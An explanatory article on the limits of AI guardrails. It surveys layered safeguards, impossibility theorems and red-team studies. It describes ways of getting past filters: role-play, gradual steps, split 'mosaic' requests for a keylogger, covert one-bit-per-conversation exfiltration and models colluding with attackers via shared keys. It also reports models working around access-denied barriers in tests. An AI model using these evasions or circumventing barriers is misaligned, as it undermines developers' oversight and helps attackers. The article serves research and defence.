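# Can AI guardrails work, and what do their failures say about catastrophic risk?

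## What guardrails are and what is in dispute

AI guardrails, also called safeguards, are the measures that developers use to stop an AI system from producing forbidden outputs or taking forbidden actions. They are needed because a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude will attempt almost any task a user can describe, including some that nobody should get help with, such as building a weapon or making sexual images of a real person.

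Developers have worked on guardrails for years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a survey of the field guided by over 100 experts, concluded that developers still cannot fully prevent even well-known and overtly harmful outputs, such as instructions for committing crimes. Few people in the field contest that. The disputes are about how much better guardrails can get and whether their present failures are a warning about far more capable systems.

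### One request and the layers around it

Suppose a thief asks a chatbot for a program that copies the saved passwords from other people's computers and sends them to him.

The developer dealt with part of this request months before the user typed it, when it chose the text the model would learn from. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual tools for filtering that text: keyword filters, and automated classifiers that remove weapons material or detailed attack methods. Filtering probably does little against password theft, because a password-stealing program rests mostly on ordinary knowledge of how browsers store files and how software sends data, and a model without that knowledge would be useless to programmers. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model can assemble a dangerous ability out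 of harmless documents, and that a user can paste missing knowledge into the conversation. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering seems to work better when it removes a whole domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrow behaviour.

So the model can very likely write the program, and refusal training has to make it decline. After the first round of training, a model has broad abilities but no built-in safety behaviour. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers, including refusals. People, or another AI model using a written set of principles, compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely.

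The model itself is a very long list of numbers, with no written rule against password stealers. To answer the thief, a computer runs his words through arithmetic with those numbers, gets a probability for every possible next fragment of a word, picks a fragment, and repeats. Refusal training adjusts the numbers until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of requests that resemble the training examples. Engineers can't tell which requests the training covers by reading the numbers. Researchers are working on mathematical proofs that a model satisfies a safety condition, but Bengio and colleagues report that these methods do not yet scale to large models.

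Training gives a model a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which is strong for requests similar to the training examples and weaker for others. Some researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in the training data. Further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can undo the refusals. Guardrails have still improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an output its guardrails should prevent, so these scores measure resistance to attack and are weak evidence of how often either model fails with ordinary users.

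The next guardrail is the system prompt, text that the company places ahead of the conversation to tell the model how to behave. The company can change it without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how, when a detector finds that a user may be after spam or malware, the company can automatically add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer. But a system prompt is only text, so the thief can write text of his own that tells the model to ignore it. Developers therefore train models to rank the company's instructions above the user's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, gives a score of 99.99% on OpenAI's own tests of that ranking.

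Classifiers are separate models that check the request on its way in and the answer on its way out. Here an engineer does write a rule: block whatever scores above a threshold. But the score comes from another trained model, so the rule moves the uncertainty to the classifier rather than removing it. *What are AI guardrails?*, an IBM explainer by Krantz and Jonker (2025), notes that a lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent content. The thief can also split the request, asking on Monday how browsers store passwords and on Tuesday, from another account, how a program uploads a file. The Frontier Model Forum lists requests split into harmless-looking steps or spread over several accounts as a weakness of classifiers that consist of a prompted language model. Fully explicit rules exist too, but they work on exact or near-exact matches. Anthropic, for example, compares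 the digital fingerprints of uploaded images with a database of known child abuse images, a method that cannot recognise a newly made picture.

Account monitoring focuses on the user more than on any single message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag suspicious conversations, trained staff who review them in context, bans, and reports to the police where a threat to others looks imminent and credible. Reviewers need the context because a message can look harmless on its own. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. For businesses that build on its models, OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that individual end users can be blocked and that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. Much of this happens late, so a user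 may already have a malicious program by the time he is banned, and the ban then only denies him help with the next one.

Limits on tools matter once the chatbot is an agent, that is, a system that can run code or act on other computers. A chatbot that only writes text can give a thief a program to run, while an agent could carry out the theft itself. Developers respond with sandboxes (closed environments with no route to the outside), second models that vet risky commands, and rules about when the agent must stop and ask. Anthropic built an option to disable its computer-use tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. In OpenAI's tests on simulated office work, a policy of asking for approval before consequential steps cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but cut Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

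### The same words from two people

Suppose a company hires a security tester to attack its own machines, and he types the same request as the thief. Only the tester should get the program, but a guardrail that relies on the text alone will treat them alike and so be wrong about one of them. More training cannot fix this, because the text does not show which of them is asking.

A basic reason AI systems can be misused is that they cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Developers try to compensate by using information about the person making the request. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk and opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. The Frontier Model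 Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who get a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. Some malicious requests are still allowed and some harmless ones refused, and OpenAI warned users that Astra's checks would sometimes stop legitimate work.

The problem is much worse for some harms than for others. In security work and biology, many requests could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, but hardly anyone has a legitimate need for a chatbot that encourages a suicidal person to act.

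### Four meanings of "achievable"

People who argue over whether reliable guardrails are achievable often have different standards in mind:

1. No forbidden output ever appears, whoever asks and however they ask.
2. Forbidden outputs are rare in ordinary use.
3. A determined attacker can get them only at high cost in time, skill or money.
4. Little harm follows in the world even when a forbidden output gets through.

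Astra shows how much these two standards can differ. One danger for an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will process. OpenAI reported that Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks on average in its internal tests. That plainly fails the first standard, but it is good performance by the second, at least for this one danger, because most pages that an agent opens in a normal day contain no attack.

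The average success rate per attempt understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.9979ⁿ, which is about 3% for fifteen attempts and about 88% for a thousand. The formula is only a rough guide, because attackers learn from earlier attempts and some scenarios may be easier to attack than others. The security firm Gray Swan tested repeated attempts directly, using a different and deliberately hard set of 1,810 attacks. It estimated that at least one attack would succeed within fifteen attempts in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether 8.5% meets the third standard depends on what the attacker stands to gain and how much work went into finding those attacks.

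Developers rely on the fourth standard for the most serious misuse. OpenAI is less worried about a single answer on biological weapons that slips past one layer, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It uses refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". The hypothesis is reasonable but unconfirmed for a weapons project that takes months. It does not apply to sexual images of real people, because a single image is already harmful.

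All four standards implicitly require a chatbot to remain useful, since one that refuses everything would meet them all and be worthless. OpenAI's own biology tests show the tradeoff. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the safety score on the most severe requests rose from 0.943 to 0.998, while the score for not refusing harmless questions fell from 0.989 to 0.978. Engineers call these wrongful refusals over-blocking. The drop is small, but for a company with hundreds of millions of users it means many wrongful refusals a day.

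### How guardrails fail

Attackers sometimes defeat guardrails. GAO describes attackers who assign the chatbot a role in which the rules supposedly do not apply, who move toward the forbidden subject in small, innocent-looking steps, or who use other AI systems to rephrase a request until a version works. Bengio and colleagues cite a public effort that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

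A guardrail can also fail when no one is trying to get around it. GAO gives the example of a system that fails to discourage a user's interest in self-harm. Training may contribute, since a model that learns from human approval can learn to pander. The danger may also be harder to detect because it is spread over a long conversation. OpenAI notes that in its hardest test cases, typically no single message reveals it.

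Sometimes the developer never installed the guardrail. This is harder to document, because companies rarely announce what they left out. The best hint comes from Bengio and colleagues, who found that developers' voluntary frameworks on severe risks give less emphasis to non-consensual intimate imagery than to other dangers, though this does not prove that a product has no filter. GAO observes that developers' incentives mostly favour performance over security, and Krantz and Jonker point out that organisations which build on openly published models take on more of the work of adding safeguards.

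A successful jailbreak is evidence about how strong a guardrail technique is. A company's failure to build a filter does not show that filters cannot work, because it is evidence about the company's priorities.

### Misuse and misalignment

The thief's request is an example of misuse, in which a person does harm with the help of a system that follows his instructions. Misalignment is when a system pursues aims or uses methods that its developer did not intend, which can happen without a malicious user. OpenAI planned Astra's safeguards around both, reasoning that a model with strong hacking abilities could cause damage by following a criminal's instructions or by taking unauthorised actions of its own.

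A test in OpenAI's system card gives a mild example of the second kind. The testers gave the models office tasks and put a barrier in the way, such as an access-denied error, which the models were meant to respect. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and the testers had switched off the outside controls that might have stopped the attempts.

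The protections against misuse and misalignment only partly overlap. To prevent misuse, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. With misalignment, the danger comes from the model itself, so a guardrail that depends on the model's good behaviour is only as reliable as that behaviour. OpenAI still treats training as the main protection against misalignment, and adds monitors that inspect the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. Some failures fit neither category well. When a chatbot answers a suicidal user badly, no one is trying to misuse it, and the chatbot probably has nothing that could be called an aim. Bengio and colleagues class both unreliable behaviour and loss of control as malfunctions, separate from malicious use.

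### The two questions

People disagree about whether guardrails can work. Some say perfect prevention is out of reach, and GAO reports that the US standards agency NIST and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured. Developers tend to argue that layers of guardrails can together make serious harm rare and difficult to cause, which is the third or fourth standard rather than the first. Others say many simple harms persist because companies have not tried hard enough to prevent them.

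People disagree about whether we can learn anything about stronger systems from these failures. Some argue that developers who cannot stop a chatbot from producing an output they have known about for years should not expect to control something far more capable. Others argue that simple failures are mostly about misuse, cost and commercial choice, and so are weak evidence about whether a powerful system would escape control. A middle view is that the failures do not predict catastrophe but do show that today's training methods give no guarantees.

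## What mathematical results rule out and what they allow

Researchers have proved several theorems about the limits of guardrails, but each one rests on assumptions, and some of those assumptions do not hold for the chatbots that people use. The theorems therefore do not prove that guardrails cannot work, though some people take them that way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), a prominent example, ends by suggesting that attackers will always find a way through.

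### Sound, permissive and exact guards

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, asked when a perfect guardrail can exist. Their technical report is a first preprint, and they present its results as consequences of much older theorems about computation. The report is mainly valuable for defining the question precisely.

A *generator* is a procedure that takes a prompt and a seed and returns a string of text. The seed stands for the random choices a chatbot makes among likely words, so the same prompt with the same seed always gives the same output. A *policy* is the set of forbidden outputs. A *guard* is a program that takes a prompt and an output and always returns either "block" or "pass".

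A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output and *permissive* if it passes every permitted one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, by blocking everything or by passing everything. An *exact* guard is both, which is what people mean by a perfect guardrail.

A policy is decidable if some algorithm, given any string, always finishes and correctly reports whether the string is forbidden. Amer and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if the generator can output every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

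If an algorithm can decide the policy, it can serve as an exact guard. The converse also holds. Suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a certain string is forbidden. They can run the generator on every combination of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until one produces that string. The search must end because every string is a possible output. They then give the guard the string and the prompt that produced it, and the verdict is correct because the guard is exact. The search and the guard together therefore decide the policy, so if no algorithm can decide it, no exact guard exists. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but decidability only requires that it finish.

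When a policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, an engineer could correct them with a list of exceptions, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. A sound guard, meaning one that never allows a forbidden output, must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones. Using a language model as the guard or letting the guard make random choices does not help, because there will still be some output on which it is wrong at least half the time.

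### Banned phrases and harmful programs

Whether a text contains a banned phrase is decidable, because a simple program can check by scanning the text once. The rule can take a little context into account, for example by banning "shoot" except where the next word is "photos". A guard can therefore enforce such a policy exactly, but the policy covers only wording, and anyone can express the same meaning in other words.

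Whether a program will do harm when someone runs it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every program. Suppose the harm is deleting the user's files. For any program P, a programmer can write a second program that runs P where it can't touch the files, then deletes them if P finishes. The second program is harmful exactly when P finishes. A guard that could separate all harmful programs from all harmless ones could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which no algorithm can do.

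Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs it on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, making the prediction wrong.

Running a harmful program in a closed environment will eventually reveal the harm. But a week without harm doesn't show that a program is safe, and no general procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program.

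A ban becomes decidable when it has a time limit. For example, a guard can check whether a program deletes files within its first million steps by running it for a million steps and watching.

Amer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two other policies. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no exact guard can block every false sentence of arithmetic and pass every true one. An exact guard also can't block every message that would lead its reader to do harm, if the reader carries out any encoded program perfectly and has unlimited time and memory. People can't do this, and they add that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion", so it has no bearing on whether a guardrail can stop a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal user.

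### Why real chatbots escape the theorem

Every commercial chatbot stops after some maximum length. Only finitely many strings fit within that length, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, and a guard that consulted the list would block exactly those strings. Strictly speaking, Theorem 1 therefore does not apply to any chatbot on the market.

This may not help much in practice, because even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters, too many to list. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the exact guard for every length limit. Their results still allow a particular system with limited outputs to have an exact guard that is short and takes little compute to run.

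Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had earlier used a similar argument about programs in *LLM Censorship*. They conceded that it does not technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but pointed to antivirus software as a sign that the problem is hard anyway, because its makers have to judge what programs will do while other people work to disguise them.

The theorem also sets no minimum on how often a guard makes mistakes. A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes can still make them extremely rarely in ordinary use, because almost all of a chatbot's answers will come from some finite set of strings. A guard that passed the permitted strings in that set and blocked everything else would be sound and would hardly ever block a legitimate answer. But someone must first know which strings in the set are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can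 work this out for every finite set. The accuracy of real classifiers has to be measured by experiment.

Amer and colleagues conclude that inspecting outputs cannot exactly enforce a rule that a system must never output X, where X depends on meaning or effect. They recommend that regulators write the rule as a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated kind of attacker. There is no general algorithm for determining from a guard's code whether it is sound, but inspectors can still prove that a particular guard is sound, or test it.

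### Stopping actions instead of judging text

A guard has to judge a program before it runs, while a monitor checks each action just before the program performs it and can stop the program there. If the harmful actions are on a fixed list, an exact monitor is easy to build because it only has to stop the program whenever the next action is on the list. For example, no guard can predict for every program whether it will ever delete the user's files, but a monitor can block the deletion when the program attempts it.

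Suppose the thief from the earlier example asks an agent to steal other people's saved passwords. The agent has to open the file where the browser keeps them. A monitor that blocks this operation will prevent the theft, however innocent the request sounded. It would work equally well if the agent had attempted the theft without being asked, because the monitor does not depend on the model's good behaviour.

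The guarantee holds only if someone specifies the harmful actions in advance, every action goes through the monitor, and the monitor can stop each one. Engineers can meet these conditions fairly well for opening a file or connecting to a network, though agents have sometimes left the scope that developers set for them. But some harmful programs perform only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, and the harm lies in what they write.

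A chatbot is harder to monitor than an agent because its only action is to deliver text to a reader. The monitor has to judge that text before delivery, which is the guard's original problem, and Amer and colleagues prove that no exact monitor exists if the policy on the text is undecidable. In this respect, developers may find it easier to make guarantees about an agent that can take many kinds of action than about a chatbot that can only write.

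### Filters that run faster than the model

Theorem 1 places no limit on a guard's running time, so a guard that needed a year for each message would count as exact but be useless. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether a filter can work if it must run much faster than the model it protects.

Most real filters are in this position, because a company has to run them on every message. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) give the example of Meta's Llama Guard 4 in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the later conference version. Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and leading chatbots have far more. A developer could pay for a filter as capable as the chatbot, but they ask why the developer would then need the untrusted chatbot at all.

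The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers. The best-known kind uses repeated squaring. For example, starting from 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 (7 × 11) each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

Someone who knows the factors 7 and 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In this case, that exponent can be replaced by its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a huge number of squarings, the puzzle's maker still gets the answer quickly. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to do the squarings one after another. Nobody has proved that no faster way exists, but decades of experience support the assumption.

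The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its solution as a key to encrypt a forbidden request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. He takes a program that writes innocent prompts and uses random digits to choose its words, and he feeds it his own digits instead. It produces an ordinary prompt, perhaps a request for a poem.
3. The filter receives the prompt. In the time it has, it cannot distinguish this prompt from one written with truly random digits.
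4. The model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

Ball and colleagues prove that for any language model and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a modified model that behaves just like the original on almost all innocent prompts. They also prove that any filter that runs much faster than this modified model can do only very slightly better than guessing at telling the disguised prompts from innocent ones.

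The authors built the modified model to carry out the last step, and they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary chatbot does not search poem requests for hidden puzzles. The theorem establishes that some models defeat every filter weaker than themselves, not that every model does. Quanta Magazine's article therefore goes too far in presenting the result as showing that every filter weaker than its model will have holes.

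Ball and colleagues defend the construction partly by arguing that weaknesses found by cryptographers have often looked artificial until criminals used them. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had long been considered a theoretical curiosity. They also argue that an outsider who imposes a filter without access to the model's internals needs one that works for any model. This second argument is strong for a regulator or customer who cannot inspect the model, but weaker for a developer that trained the model and can at least look for strange behaviour, although developers cannot determine a model's dispositions from its parameters either. Attackers also don't need time-lock puzzles to exploit the gap in power between filter and model, because some real filters have missed requests written in a simple cipher that the chatbot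 could decode.

If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the attacker can write harmful prompts that even filters much more powerful than the model can't distinguish from harmless ones. This could matter for misalignment, since the model would actively help get past its own guardrails.

An output filter could recognise a plain bomb recipe even if the request for it got past the prompt filter, so Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about outputs. For any model, there exist a modified model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the modified model's harmful outputs from the original's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

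The measure of harm represents real-world outcomes, which neither the filter nor the model can look up. The paper's example of an output whose harm is hard to judge is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the business exclude certain clients.

They also note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their output theorem therefore has little to do with most simple harms, such as sexual images or bomb recipes in plain English. It would matter more for future systems whose plans people cannot evaluate.

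They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe and that auditors should have access to the model's internals. The proofs support this if "safe" means a guarantee that covers every possible model. The proofs do not show that access to the internals would be enough.

### Answers in code and answers in pieces

An output filter that recognises a recipe in plain English may miss the same recipe when it is encoded. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a filter must block forbidden texts in every encoding, its only consistent options are to permit everything or to permit nothing. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter does not know which codes the user can undo. Any permitted text might then be a forbidden text in encoded form. The result holds even when outputs have a maximum length.

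This is consistent with the finding that an exact guard exists for outputs of limited length, because Amer and colleagues treat the forbidden outputs as a fixed set of strings, while Glukhov and colleagues make them depend on what the reader can decode.

In practice an attacker has to choose a code before knowing the answer, so the output will often look like gibberish, which a filter could refuse. Glukhov and colleagues describe a slower attack that avoids this. The user asks the model to convert the forbidden answer into binary and reveal one digit per conversation, using one harmless sentence for 0 and another for 1. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character answer would take 8,000 conversations, which a company that monitors accounts has a good chance of noticing. The user also has to explain the scheme in the prompts, where an input filter might catch it. Glukhov and colleagues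 accept that their theorem does not cover filters that examine the prompt and the answer together.

The thief who splits his request between accounts is using what the paper calls Mosaic Prompts, a way to assemble something forbidden from permitted answers. The paper's example is a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. In three separate conversations, the user asks for an email inviting the recipient to download an attachment, a function that records keystrokes in a file, and a function that sends a file to a remote server. Each request has ordinary uses. Even a guard that judged every answer correctly could pass all three, because none is forbidden by itself.

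The attack only works for someone who knows how to divide the task and combine the answers, though they may be able to learn that from the model too. The letters of the alphabet are enough to write any recipe, but they don't help someone who doesn't know the recipe. The danger therefore depends on how much of the necessary knowledge is in the pieces rather than in the plan for combining them. The attack probably matters for malware and perhaps for weapons. It matters much less for a suicidal user, who isn't trying to assemble anything.

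Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should address forbidden outputs with ordinary computer security tools, such as access controls and user monitoring, instead of expecting a better classifier to solve the problem.

### Behaviours that training makes rare

Refusal training changes the model itself, so the theorems about filters do not cover it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) studies what training can achieve if it makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it.

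*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* treats a model as a mixture of two writers, one badly behaved and one well behaved. The bad writer has a small weight *w*, which training reduces. A prompt changes the weights as evidence changes a probability, so text typical of the bad writer makes the model more likely to continue in that style. The number *β* measures how different the two writers are. Each sentence in the bad writer's style adds, on average, at least *β* to the natural logarithm of the odds favouring the bad writer.

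The bad writer therefore takes over after roughly ln(1/*w*) / *β* sentences. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and *γ* is a negative number that the bad writer's average score never exceeds. For any small margin *ε*, the theorem guarantees that some prompt of length (ln(1/*w*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4) / *β* brings the model's average score below *γ* + *ε*.

Because of the logarithm, developers gain little protection by making bad behaviour rarer. In experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues found plausible values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/*w*) and 5 to 20 for *β*. A value of 18 means that the bad writer has a weight of about one in 66 million. Even so, over these ranges the formula ln(1/*w*) / *β* gives a prompt of only about one to six sentences. If further training made the behaviour a million times rarer, the attacker would need only about 0.7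 to 2.8 more sentences.

The researchers tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. They trained a copy of the model to behave disagreeably, sampled text from the copy, and used that text as a prompt for the original. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. Adding a standard system prompt asking for good behaviour delayed the shift by about one sentence. The copy was only a stand-in for the bad writer, because researchers have no way to extract such a component from a real model.

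Real models probably meet the assumption that training leaves some trace of a behaviour, since a language model gives almost every continuation some probability. The theorem also assumes that the bad writer stays bad, and clearly different from the good one, whatever the prompt. Wolf and colleagues tested this on attitudes such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. Even a model that behaves badly cannot reveal how to make a nerve agent if it never learned the method, however long the prompt.

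The theorem covers a model with no filters around it and no limit on the length of prompts. A limit might help, since a better-trained model takes a longer prompt to make it misbehave, but it would prevent users from submitting long documents. A chatbot's refusal early in a conversation also helps, because it becomes part of the text the chatbot continues from, and the attacker has to write more to overcome it.

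Wolf and colleagues also found that *β* was about five times larger in the trained chatbot than in the same model before that training. They conjecture that training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger on purpose.

### Has anyone proved that guardrails cannot work?

The theorems rule out a general guarantee that a text checker will block everything forbidden and nothing else, for every policy and every model. They do not show how often a guardrail fails or how much work an attacker needs to do. They also mostly treat one layer at a time. An attacker on a real service has to get past the model's training, the filters and the account monitoring together, though there is no proof that these layers are enough.

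The theorems showing that no algorithm can verify every possible program still allow proofs about particular programs. Amer and colleagues give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which engineers have proved correct. The engineers only had to verify one system that they had designed, which is much easier than judging any program they might be given. Nobody can yet do the same for a large language model, but that is a limit of current methods, not a consequence of these theorems.

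No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish running. Alfonseca and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), used this result to argue that no algorithm can determine, for every machine, whether it will harm humans. Their argument does not show that every powerful machine will escape control, because builders could choose a restricted design or put a monitor between the machine and the actions they fear.

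### The cost of an imperfect guardrail

If some attacks will succeed, a developer needs to know how much loss to expect from them. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least *α* × *σ* × *λ*, where *α* is the probability that a given use of the system is by an attacker, *σ* is the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and *λ* is the smallest loss that such an output causes.

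To take invented numbers, suppose that one use in a million comes from an attacker, that 1% of attacks succeed, and that each success causes $1 million of damage. The bound is then one cent per use, or $10 million over a billion uses. A company might reasonably accept that much damage if the system is worth far more than a cent per use to the people who rely on it.

Now suppose that each success causes $10 billion of damage, as a serious biological attack might. About ten attacks still succeed in a billion uses, but the bound is now $100 billion in total, or $100 per use, which few chatbot conversations could justify. A guardrail that is acceptable for one harm can therefore be unacceptable for another.

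The developer could bring the cost back to one cent per use by cutting the attackers' success rate from 1% to one in a million. It could also make attackers rarer, for example by giving only vetted researchers access to the dangerous functions, or reduce the damage through measures outside the AI system, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A high accuracy score in ordinary use would not show that attackers rarely succeed, because they choose the inputs on which the guardrail is weakest.

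Realistic numbers are hard to find. Companies can estimate *σ* by paying experts to attack their systems, but the estimate can become useless as soon as someone publishes a jailbreak that works for everyone. *α* is even harder to estimate, because successful attackers have good reason to look like ordinary users.

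## Laboratory experiments on filters and refusal training

The theorems don't show how often a real guardrail fails, so researchers measure it. They send forbidden requests to a protected model, usually as jailbreaks, which reword or disguise the request, and a judge decides which answers are harmful. The share of attacks that get a harmful answer is the *attack success rate*. They also send legitimate requests, and the share that the guardrail wrongly blocks is the *false-positive rate*. Researchers need both rates to judge a guardrail.

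### How the measurements can mislead

Results depend heavily on which requests and attacks the researchers choose. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paid people to try to get past one of Anthropic's filters and obtain answers to ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 30 of the attackers' reports contained a substantial answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest.

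They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training but no filter. About 14% of one set of attacks succeeded against it, while 86% of another set succeeded against a later version of the same model. These figures don't show that the later version was weaker, because the 14% comes from attacks by people who were trying to slip past a filter. They had probably changed their questions so much that even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only about 16% of the time.

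The judge is usually a program, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. Crude judges look for telltale phrases. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were actually refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. It estimates that such judges flag about 90% of real successes but also about 30% of harmless answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed. The judge flags 45 of them, plus 285 of the 950 failures, so the researchers report a success rate of 33% instead of 5%.

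Language models make better judges, but still make mistakes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared one with human experts on a sample of 600 attempts. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks. With those error rates, a true success rate of 5% would be measured as about 6%, and a true rate of 50% as about 39%, so the judge makes weak defences look better than they are. In biology it missed a third of the jailbreaks. The human experts specialised in red-teaming rather than biology, so some of their verdicts may also be wrong.

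Researchers also have to decide how much harmful detail counts as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a comparison of six judges, counts a partly successful attack as a success when the verdict must be yes or no. That may be too strict on the defence, because an attack that gets past the guardrails can also make the model's answers much worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

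A filter's false-positive rate depends on where the developer sets its threshold. *CT0* (2026) reports that at one setting, a filter caught 88.9% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. At a stricter setting, it caught 95.5% and wrongly flagged 16.2%. The test had only 210 harmless requests, so these false-positive rates represent about 14 and 34 mistakes. The harmless requests were also designed to resemble attacks, and the filter would presumably make fewer mistakes on ordinary conversations.

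Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a filter rates a randomly chosen harmful request as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. The filter in *CT0* had a high AUROC, 0.966 out of 1, but it still flagged one harmless request in fifteen. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends that researchers choose a false-positive rate that a real service could tolerate, then report how many attacks of each kind the filter catches at that rate. An average over all attacks can hide one kind that nearly always gets through.

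### Twelve defences that failed a second test

An attack success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The inventors had typically tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks, or against general-purpose automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The paper has since appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference.

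The twelve defences covered most of the common approaches. Three added instructions to the model's prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any text from an untrusted source. Two of these had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of prompt injections, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. Three other defences trained the model on examples of attacks. The attack success rate against one of them, Meta SecAlign, rose from a reported 2% to 96%, and another, Circuit Breakers, failed against every request in the test.

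Four of the defences were filters. Adapted attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks did not look obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would have blocked many more legitimate inputs. Three of the four filters were built on BERT, an early, small language model, which left them much weaker than the chatbots they protected.

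The remaining two defences relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. One, MELON, runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that occur in both runs. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the check and 95% when the attacker did.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with over 500 participants. In a selection of scenarios that allowed a comparison, their automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them broke it. Even so, it suggests that a defence that resists automated attacks may still fail against a person.

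The inventors' tests went wrong because the inventors could adjust a defence until it stopped the attacks on the list. The low success rates showed only that the defence stopped those attacks, and a real attacker can try others. Inventors who try to adapt their attacks to the defence can still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences for systems such as image classifiers, although the inventors of those defences had attempted adaptive tests. Nasr and colleagues recommend that inventors spend time trying to break their own defences by hand, and that companies give outside testers full details of the defence.

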